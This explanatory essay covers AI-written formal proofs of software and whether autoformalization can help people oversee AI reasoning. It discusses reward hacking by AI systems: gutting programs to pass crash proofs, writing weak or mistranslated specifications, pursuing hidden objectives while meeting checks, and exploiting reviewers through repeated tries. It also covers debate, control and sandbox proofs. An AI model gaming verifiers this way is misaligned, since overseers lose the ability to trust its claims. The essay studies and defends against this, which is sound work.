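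Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says a typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The report gives a total of 180 million lines, while Keles (2026) mentions a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. At 600,000 lines each, 239 proofs would total about 143 million lines, which is much closer to OpenNET's figure.

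Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to produce.

The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). People don't need to read the proofs, but they still have to trust the harnesses, the theorem statements and the descriptions of the processor and Linux. Claude's patches also need an audit, because an agent could make a program crash-free by removing functionality. The system therefore penalizes patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. Lim and colleagues say that the cost of generating the proofs, among other things, still needs to come down.

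The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET notes that it leaves out faults in the hardware, problems between parallel threads, and libraries that a program loads while running.
- It concerns a special RISC-V version of each library. Most people run a different version, on a different processor.
- If Claude patched a library, the proof is about the patched version, so users benefit only once they install the patch.
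- The 239 proofs are not a success rate. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove.

The largest limit is the property being proved, that a program never crashes. Software could generate the theorems because this property means the same thing for every program. But a program can be wrong without crashing, as when a shop's website charges customers twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks unwritten rules for how it should work, and points out that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write those rules down before a proof can exclude logic bugs.

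### A correct proof about a library with a bug

Even a proof that a library's test never crashes does not show that the library never crashes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading data in pieces. Its reading function should never copy more bytes than remain, but by mistake it uses the total size as the limit. Suppose that a program reads 64 bytes of data in two pieces:

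| Call | Starts at byte | Bytes requested | Bytes remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 40 | 64 | copies 40 bytes, correctly |
| Second | 40 | 40 | 24 | copies 40 bytes, 16 of them from beyond the end |

The second call reads memory that doesn't belong to the data, which can crash a program or leak secrets. The library's fuzz test reads only once, from the start, where the total and remaining sizes are equal. OSS-Verify can therefore prove that this test never crashes on any input under 64 MB, although an ordinary program that reads twice will trigger the bug.

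Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of calls and lets through only the legal ones. For example, it would allow two reads in a row but not a read after the data has been closed. A proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges, because proofs about arbitrarily long sequences are much harder.

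An agent also has to work out which sequences of calls are legal, using the library's code and documentation. The researchers then checked the harnesses by hand. If the agent wrongly concluded that a program may read only once, the harness would exclude the second call and the proof would miss the bug again.

### When the model is not the program

A proof about a model of a program can also fail to apply to the real program because the two differ. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post from the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome this as a way to find bugs but object to treating it as evidence that the rest of the code is correct. They argue that as AI makes proofs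 easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes getting the specification and the model right, because a proof checker can't check either one.

Arithmetic is a simple example. In C, the language of many of these libraries, a common type of whole number stops at 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 1 to that gives 0. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit. If a model translates the C numbers as natural numbers, Lean can prove that n + 1 is always greater than n. The proof is correct, but the C program can still fail when a number wraps around to 0.

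Larger models make errors that are harder to notice. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark that asks language models for formal descriptions of real systems. One task was to describe etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, the descriptions scored near 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

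One of the two main ways to close this gap is to test the model against the program. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents rewrote functions of the standard Python interpreter in Lean, including the way C's numbers wrap around. They compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions, or 16 percent of the interpreter, have passed, and the project has produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The tests make a serious mismatch unlikely, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

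The other way is to start from the machine code, as OSS-Verify does, so that no language model has to interpret the program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86, a far more widely used type of processor. Leip points out that this also removes the need to trust the compiler, since the proof covers the compiler's output. The formal description of the processor still has to be right, but it is the same for every program, so one careful review can serve many proofs.

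### Specifications that ask for too little

A specification can be wrong even if the model of the program is perfect. A presentation by Lean (2026) gives the central theorem for a version of the compression library zlib that an AI had rewritten in Lean. With shorter names, it is:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (limit : Nat) (h : data.size ≤ limit) :
    decompress (compress data level) limit = .ok data
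```

In words, decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, as long as the original is no larger than a chosen limit. This is a useful guarantee, because a mistake here would destroy people's data. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it, without compressing anything. The theorem doesn't guarantee that other programs can read the compressed files either. (In a separate part of the Anthropic project, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format.)

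An agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to write a weak specification. Tolmach and Klaus describe a related failure from the benchmark FaithformBench. A translator received the step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", which is false because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The translation made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became vacuously true. All the specially trained translators in the study made false steps provable in this way, and those best at translating correct statements did so most often.

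The same post cites a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones. LLM judges are the cheapest form of review, but they missed a quarter of these failures.

Human specialists also make mistakes when writing specifications. Symbolic Software (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the specification of libcrux, a verified encryption library. Code that met this specification would compute the wrong function. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developers at the time, but others can easily check the constant.

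Announcements can also claim more than a proof covers. In October 2025, the company Succinct announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton later found that the work established strong properties for certain parts, and listed known limits and newly discovered gaps. Keles, who is optimistic about the technology, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that systems described this way still have bugs.

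Some programs have no precise definition to check against. For Python, the standard interpreter in effect defines the language. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. The remaining differences, about 850, were all known special cases.

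### Who reads the specification?

If agents write the code and the proofs, people are left to review the specification. In *PDD Kit* (GitHub Next, 2026), a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft Research, a team first agrees on a specification of what the software should do and signs off on it. Agents then write the code, and Verus checks it against the specification, with ordinary tests where a proof isn't possible. The project's diagram shows people spending less time on review, but its proportions are illustrative rather than measured.

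The specification for a complex program can be long. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. At 40 lines to a page, that is 650 pages, more than four times as much as for the classification of finite simple groups.

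A mathematician can check a formal theorem against a sentence in a paper, but most software has no such sentence to check its specification against. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) argues that whether a specification is right usually depends on how the software interacts with the outside world, so the question is not purely technical. For instance, forward secrecy does not protect a message from someone who picks up an unlocked phone, and whether that matters depends on who uses the app and what they fear.

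### Checking a chatbot against company policy

Companies do have written sentences to start from. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate a company's policy document into logical rules, so that a solver can test a chatbot's answers against them. Suppose that a policy contains this sentence: "Staff may claim a hotel room if the trip lasts more than one day and a manager approved it in advance." A translator might turn it into the rule

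claim ↔ (days > 1 and approved in advance)

where ↔ means "if and only if". The solver can then sort the chatbot's answers:

| Chatbot's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your two-day trip was approved in advance, so you can claim the hotel." | follows from the rule | Both conditions hold. |
| "Your trip took one day, but you can claim the hotel." | contradicts the rule | One condition fails. |
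| "Your manager approved the trip in advance, so you can claim the hotel." | neither | It is wrong if the trip took one day. |

The third verdict is especially useful because the solver can identify the missing condition and the chatbot can ask about it. But the verdicts depend on the translation. The original sentence has "if", not "if and only if". Read literally, it doesn't forbid claims for shorter trips, so the second answer wouldn't contradict it. Most readers would assume that the company meant to exclude those trips. The company can say what it meant, so the meaning of a policy is easier to settle than that of an old textbook or a law. Policies can still be hard to translate if, like some of the Texas statutes, they contain nested conditions and exceptions.

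The chatbot's answers also need translating. A company can review its rules once, but it can't have a person review the translation of every answer. If the translator treats "your manager has approved the trip" as "approved in advance", an answer about a late approval will pass. The solver also can't check whether the manager approved the trip, because that requires a record or a witness. If the policy allows only "reasonable" hotel costs, someone has to choose a limit or decide each case.

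### Is the footbridge safe?

Everyday arguments have more of these gaps. Suppose that an engineer has to decide whether to open a footbridge for a parade:

> Tests show that each of the two cables can hold at least 300 kilonewtons. At most 200 people will be on the bridge, with an average weight of at most 1 kilonewton. The cables share the load equally, so each will carry at most a third of what it can hold. The bridge is therefore safe to open.

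One kilonewton is the weight of about 100 kilograms. The argument translates into Lean as follows, with all weights in kilonewtons:

```lean
theorem open_bridge
    (people weight load share strength : ℝ) (Safe : Prop)
    (h1 : people ≤ 200)                    -- a forecast
    (h2 : 0 ≤ weight) (h3 : weight ≤ 1)    -- an estimate
    (h4 : load = people * weight)          -- a model of the load
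    (h5 : share = load / 2)                -- a model of the bridge
    (h6 : 300 ≤ strength)                  -- a measurement
    (h7 : 3 * share ≤ strength → Safe) :   -- a meaning for "safe"
    Safe := by
  apply h7
  have h : people * weight ≤ 200 * 1 :=
    mul_le_mul h1 h3 h2 (by norm_num)
  rw [h5, h4]
  linarith
```

The proof is simple arithmetic. The people weigh at most 200 kilonewtons, so each cable carries at most 100 kilonewtons, and three times that is no more than 300 kilonewtons. Lean can guarantee this step and would reject the proof if the engineer had multiplied wrongly.

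Everything else depends on the premises. An organizer can enforce the limit of 200 people by counting at the entrance. The figure for the cables' strength comes from tests, which may no longer apply if a cable has rusted. "Safe" here means the cables could hold three times the load. Engineers can defend that margin by pointing to experience and past accidents, but no calculation shows that a factor of 3 is safe and 2.9 is not.

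The translation also exposes a premise left unstated in the English. `h4` means that the cables carry only the people, but they also carry the bridge. If the deck weighs 200 kilonewtons, the total load can reach 400, so each cable carries up to 200 of the 300 it can hold, and the margin falls from 3 to 1.5. Lean still accepts the theorem, because `open_bridge` is correct for a bridge that weighs nothing. If someone corrects `h4` to include the deck, the conclusion no longer follows and the proof fails. Writing out the premises makes the omission easier to notice, but only for a reader who knows that the deck adds a significant load.

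Doubts about the premises accumulate, as they do in a long chain of definitions. Apart from the meaning of "safe", the argument has five main premises: the number of people, their weight, the model of the load, the equal sharing and the strength. If each has an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77 percent. If a premise is false, the conclusion might still be true, since the cables may be stronger than assumed, but the proof would no longer establish it.

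Medical arguments often depend on words such as "usually" and "most", which are hard to formalize. Consider the argument "This drug cures most patients with the infection, and this patient has the infection, so the drug will cure this patient." If a translator turns "most" into "all", the conclusion follows but the first premise is false. If the translator keeps "most", the premise may be true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A faithful version would conclude only that the drug will probably work, and it would need the extra premise that this patient resembles those the drug was tested on. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the premises, but a doctor would have to judge whether the patient is similar enough, based on age, other illnesses and medicines.

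## Could autoformalization keep the oversight of AI reasoning manageable?

AI systems now write far more argument than people can read. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that a draft of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Alpöge, who considered the draft "slop", published a four-page brief and the Lean code instead. Lean can check the proof of a theorem in place of a human reader. Whether it could do the same for AI reasoning in general matters for oversight, which is how people judge and correct what AI systems produce, including work they could not have done themselves.

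### The argument and its premises

The case for using autoformalization in this way has five premises:

1. AI models give their reasons in ordinary language.
2. They produce more reasoning than people can check.
3. A person or a program can translate the claims that matter most into a formal language.
4. Checking a translation takes much less work than checking the argument.
5. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

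If all five hold, people can check the translations and leave the arguments to the machine.

Models usually give their reasons in words, but these may not be the reasons that led to the answer. A formal version of the stated reasons covers only what the model wrote down.

There is strong evidence that people can't check everything. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe human attention as the scarce resource on which mathematics depends, and they call OpenAI's October release of 722 papers "industrial pollution" because it uses up so much of that attention. Sampling would help only partly. If 5 percent of the 722 papers contained a serious error, a random sample of 50 would have a more than 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Readers would then know that the collection has errors, but not which of the 672 unchecked papers to distrust.

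Translation is a much bigger obstacle. Mike Dodds' essay for Galois, *Specifications Don't Exist*, distinguishes what is difficult from what just takes a lot of work. AI has reduced the work of producing proofs, but deciding what a system should do when nobody has written that down is still difficult. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests using formal verification to prove that AI-written code or containment measures meet precise specifications. It also concludes that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. The software proofs of 2026 are progress in verifying code, but they don't provide that assurance about the models that write it.

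How long a translation takes to check depends on the claim. If comparing one formal statement with its paper takes an hour, one specialist would need just over six working weeks to check the roughly 252 main theorems that OpenAI formalized. The specifications for Signal's code would take far longer to check. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) finds no objective way to compare a formal version of a physical concept with its description in words.

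The premise about the checker is nearly true. Despite the kernel bugs of summer 2026, anyone can recheck an important proof with several independent programs.

The argument therefore works well for mathematics that uses reviewed definitions and for precise properties of software. It is much weaker for a model's advice about medicine, policy or its own future behaviour, because people would have to argue about whether the translation is accurate.

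### What a checked proof shows about the model

Even where the argument works, overseers may learn little about a system from a true theorem it proved. They could use formal checks to certify a final claim, audit the reasoning behind it, or reward a model during training.

| Use | What success shows | What remains unknown about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a final claim | The formal statement is true. | why it chose this claim, and what it left out |
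| Auditing the reasoning | Each translated step follows from its premises. | whether these were its actual reasons |
| Rewarding accepted proofs | The model gets better at producing them. | whether it learned to reason well or to satisfy the test |

A proof certifies only the claim it states. Suppose an agent writes a payment program and proves that no account balance can fall below zero. The theorem may be useful, but the program could still send every customer's address to a stranger, because the theorem doesn't cover addresses. *FormalJudge* (2026), which applies formal verification to the oversight of AI agents, acknowledges that someone who understands the checks could design an agent that meets its specifications while pursuing hidden objectives. A model can also mislead people using only true theorems, for example by proving ten facts about a bridge's cables while leaving out the effect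 of wind.

A certified claim can be useful even if the model is dishonest, because the kernel still rejects incorrect proofs. This protection is limited to what the formal statement covers.

If Lean refutes a faithfully translated step, the written argument is wrong at that point, but the error may be accidental. If a model's false steps nearly always favoured the answer that earned a reward, an overseer would have reason to suspect that they were not accidental. Step-by-step checking could supply the data to test for this pattern, but its own errors would have to be rare enough not to create it.

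Min and colleagues cite a finding that training on mathematics with checkable rewards can also improve a model's reasoning in other fields. This is evidence that a skill can transfer, but not that the training makes a model honest, since better reasoning is just as useful to a model that deceives people.

### Fifty tries at a false claim

The hardest objection to the argument is that the model under oversight may also do the translating, which gives it some control over what the checker tests. If its claim is false, a faithful translation will never pass, but a translation into a statement that is easier to prove might.

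Suppose that 1 translation in 100 is wrong in a way that makes a false claim provable, and that review misses one such error in six. The chance that a false claim passes on one try is

1/100 × 1/6 = 1/600, or about 0.17 percent.

If the model makes *n* independent tries and needs only one to succeed, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − 1/600)ⁿ:

| Independent tries | Chance that a false claim passes |
|---|---|
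| 1 | 0.17% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 500 | 57% |

These rates are plausible. An error rate of 1 percent is near the low end of the published range, and the best judge on LeanReviewBench was wrong in about one case in six, counting both faulty formalizations it accepted and correct ones it rejected. Repair loops and teams of agents can easily make 50 attempts.

Real tries are not fully independent, which can limit the chance that a false claim gets through. Suppose the reviewer misses every bad translation for one in six false claims but catches every bad translation for the rest. The chance that a false claim gets through is then 6.6 percent after 50 tries, and it never rises above 16.7 percent however often the model tries. But a model that discovers which claims the reviewer can't judge could concentrate on those and succeed nearly every time.

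How much harm this does depends on how many false claims the model puts forward. Suppose that a system presents 1,000 claims, makes up to 50 tries at each, and proves all the true ones:

| | 100 claims are false | 900 claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 900 | 100 |
| False claims accepted | 8 | 72 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 0.9% | 42% |

A user with a mostly reliable model would hardly notice the problem. But the same procedure would give very poor protection against models that are often wrong or have an incentive to mislead, and oversight has to work for those models too. With only one try per claim, the share in the right-hand column would be about 1.5 percent.

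### How training can favour easy statements

Training can have the same effect as repeated tries, even without any intent to cheat. Suppose that a system translates 1,000 true claims, 990 of them faithfully and 10 into much easier statements. It proves all 10 easy statements but only 45 percent of the faithful ones, or about 446. Mistranslations then make up 2.2 percent of the rewarded proofs, compared with 1 percent of the translations.

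If the next version of the model reproduces this mixture and the process repeats, the share of mistranslations grows to about 5 percent after two rounds, 10 percent after three and 35 percent after five. Real training doesn't copy the rewarded examples so exactly, so these figures illustrate only the direction in which training would push that share.

Review can reverse that trend. If a reviewer catches five of every six mistranslations before the model receives its reward, the share of mistranslations falls to about 0.4 percent after one round. Mistranslations spread only if the fraction the reviewer misses is larger than the fraction of faithful statements the prover can prove. This happens more easily on hard problems, because the prover can prove fewer of the faithful statements. If it can prove only 10 percent of them, the share of mistranslations rises instead, to about 1.7 percent,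 even with the same reviewer.

The reviewer may also miss a larger share of mistranslations as training goes on, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. The model is rewarded only for the mistranslations that the reviewer misses, so it learns to make more of that kind. A reviewer who missed one in six at the start might miss half of them later.

The order of the checks also matters. Min and colleagues describe Szegedy's design as a system that proposes several formal versions of a text, keeps those it can prove, and only then compares them with the source. Mistranslations that are easy to prove survive this filter while many faithful versions drop out, so the final comparison has to be especially good. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* adds that an AI system gets little useful feedback on formalization during training, because it is hard to verify whether a formalization is acceptable.

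### Have models exploited formal tests?

Models have already taken shortcuts of this kind, for example by redefining objects on AutoformBench and adding hypotheses in the double-rounding project. They need not have intended to deceive, since a system that searches for code the checker accepts will sometimes find a shortcut.

The specially trained translators on FaithformBench are a closer match to the worry about training. They turned false steps into provable statements, possibly because they had learned to produce statements that look like good theorems, and a false step doesn't look like one. They may instead have been repairing what they took to be mistakes. Either way, the translation hides the false step from an overseer.

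In Ospanov and colleagues' study of Herald, the LLM judge was slightly stricter than people when Herald had one attempt per statement, but far more lenient when it had 128. Herald's attempts were not aimed at fooling the judge, so a system trained to satisfy the judge might fool it more efficiently.

None of these studies trained a translator on a formal reward and measured how its mistranslations changed during training. Such an experiment would need human labels at each stage, because the automatic judge might become less accurate as the translator improved.

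In the Xena post on checked proofs, Buzzard considers it too simple to say either that any paper with Lean code must be correct or that Lean verification shows very little because Lean has bugs and AI systems exploit flaws in tests (reward hacking). The cases above support Buzzard, because each shortcut changed the statement or the definitions, and an overseer can prevent such changes.

### Keeping control of the statement

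The most direct defence is for people to write or approve the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. The model can then attempt the proof any number of times, because more attempts don't make a false statement more likely to be accepted unless the checker has a bug. Without such a bug, only repeated attempts at writing the statement are dangerous.

This works well for a known theorem, but an AI system that does research may produce claims nobody expected. The system could then propose a formal statement for each claim, and a person could approve or correct it before the proof search begins. The reviewer would not yet know which version is easy to prove, so ease of proof could influence the choice only through the system's proposal. This would take human time, and translating 50 theorems for the Annals Challenge took ten months.

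A second model could translate the claim without seeing the proof or being rewarded if a proof succeeds. An overseer would accept the statement only if the two translations are strictly equivalent. Adding a second reviewer can help in the same way. If each reviewer independently misses one error in six, the second reduces the chance that a false claim passes within 50 tries from 8 percent to about 1.4 percent. The chance stays at 8 percent if both miss the same errors.

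*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests withholding some formal specifications from the people who build an AI system, so that they can serve as an independent test. This could also apply to agents that write software. An agent that stops a program from crashing by removing half its features might pass the test it knows about, but it would probably fail a hidden test that requires those features to work. The hidden test loses its value if its results are used to train the agent.

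If the system is limited to five attempts, a false claim in the example has a 0.8 percent chance of passing. An overseer needs a record of every attempt, including discarded ones, because a polished statement doesn't show how many attempts came before it. A strict limit also loses some true claims that the system would have translated correctly with more attempts.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) urges special care before people let AI write both the specifications and the proofs. It recommends reviewing specifications and testing them, including by fuzzing. A specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in order but not to contain the original items. An empty list would meet that specification, and random tests would quickly show that it is too weak.

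### From Szegedy's hope to "guaranteed safe AI"

Szegedy saw autoformalization as a route to general reasoning, with translation and proof improving each other. Progress in mathematics has supported much of this hope. General reasoning, however, requires formal descriptions of everything a system reasons about, and these rarely exist outside mathematics.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Szegedy, proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI" that tries to supply these descriptions. It has three parts:

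- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of harm

The footbridge argument is a small example. Its world model describes how people load the cables, its specification requires a safety margin of three, and its verifier is Lean. The proof was correct, but the world model left out the weight of the deck. Dalrymple and colleagues would reply that people can inspect and improve an explicit world model. This is an advantage over an AI model's unstated assumptions, but it doesn't ensure anyone will notice the omission.

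Some critics object mainly to the size of the claims. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours formal verification as one of several methods but argues that many papers promise too much. A reply to the post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* accepts some of the post's criticism of the more extreme claims by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, but objects that the post treats Dalrymple and colleagues' plan as essentially the same and never engages with its details. The difference matters because a bound on the probability of harm, given stated assumptions, is a more modest goal than a proof that an AI system can't do harm.

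A narrower programme aims to secure the computers that AI runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because agents may act in ways that people can't fully monitor. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. A proof that an agent can't leave its sandbox would be useful whatever the agent's goals. This approach avoids the hardest translations, because "the program can't open a network connection" is much easier to state formally than "the agent means well".

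Researchers also disagree about how hard the whole problem is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organization Resolution. Yudkowsky expects current human institutions to be unable to align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Their dispute bears on the calculations above because nobody can assume that reviewers will catch five of every six errors made by a model far more capable than they are.

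Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. A formal checker is an unusually reliable grader, but it can check only the statements it is given.

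### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Some mathematicians doubt that a machine check can replace human judgment, even when the formal statement is right. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman will say he knows a result is true only after he has studied it and become convinced.

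The essay draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. The prover tries to establish a claim, and the skeptic resists until the argument leaves no choice but to accept it. Friedman thinks Lean mechanizes the skeptic's role, but finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for human skepticism. Friedman uses an example from the mathematician David Bessis to show what would be missing. Someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a third, and by failing will see why the claim holds.

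Trusting Lean means trusting other people's work, as does trusting a journal's referees. But anyone with enough computing power can repeat Lean's check, even using a kernel that someone else wrote. A person can also read the formal statement instead of trusting the model's summary of it. People overseeing AI may not be able to reduce their reliance on authority any further, because they can't understand every argument themselves.

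Others set a higher standard for proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it. DeMillo and Lipton defend a view they first published with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it. They object to automated proof because the formal statement may be wrong, every checker may need another checker, and a result that nobody understands may be of little use. Hales, by contrast, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science.

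These positions partly concern different questions. Formal checking is much more useful to an engineer who relies on a verified program than to a committee deciding whether to follow an AI system's research plan. The engineer needs the program to work and may never want to understand the proof, but the committee has to judge assumptions that no theorem covers, so it needs to understand the reasons behind the plan.

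### Debate between models

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a way to oversee AI reasoning without a formal language. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges which made the better case. The hope is that a false argument has a weak point and that an equally capable opponent will find it. The judge then only has to settle that point instead of reading the whole argument.

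In a debate about the footbridge, one model would argue that the bridge is safe and the other would reply that the argument ignores the weight of the deck. A judge could understand this without knowing Lean. With autoformalization, a reader would notice the missing premise only if they thought of the deck, while a debate gives the second model a reason to look for it. Debate can also handle words such as "most" and "reasonable" that are hard to formalize.

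Debate gives a much weaker guarantee than formal proof, since a person can misjudge an exchange that Lean would settle mechanically. A dishonest debater might also build an argument so long and tangled that nobody can locate its flaw, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to this problem among the conditions debate would need, along with good human input and a guarantee that the models explore enough arguments during training. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a newer protocol that addresses the problem, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

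The two methods could work together. Debaters could identify the few claims a dispute depends on and translate those that are precise enough into Lean. A proof would settle them, and the human judge could focus on the rest. The debaters could also argue about whether each translation is faithful. If one debater substituted an easier statement, its opponent would have an incentive to expose it, provided the opponent can recognize the mistake and doesn't make the same one.
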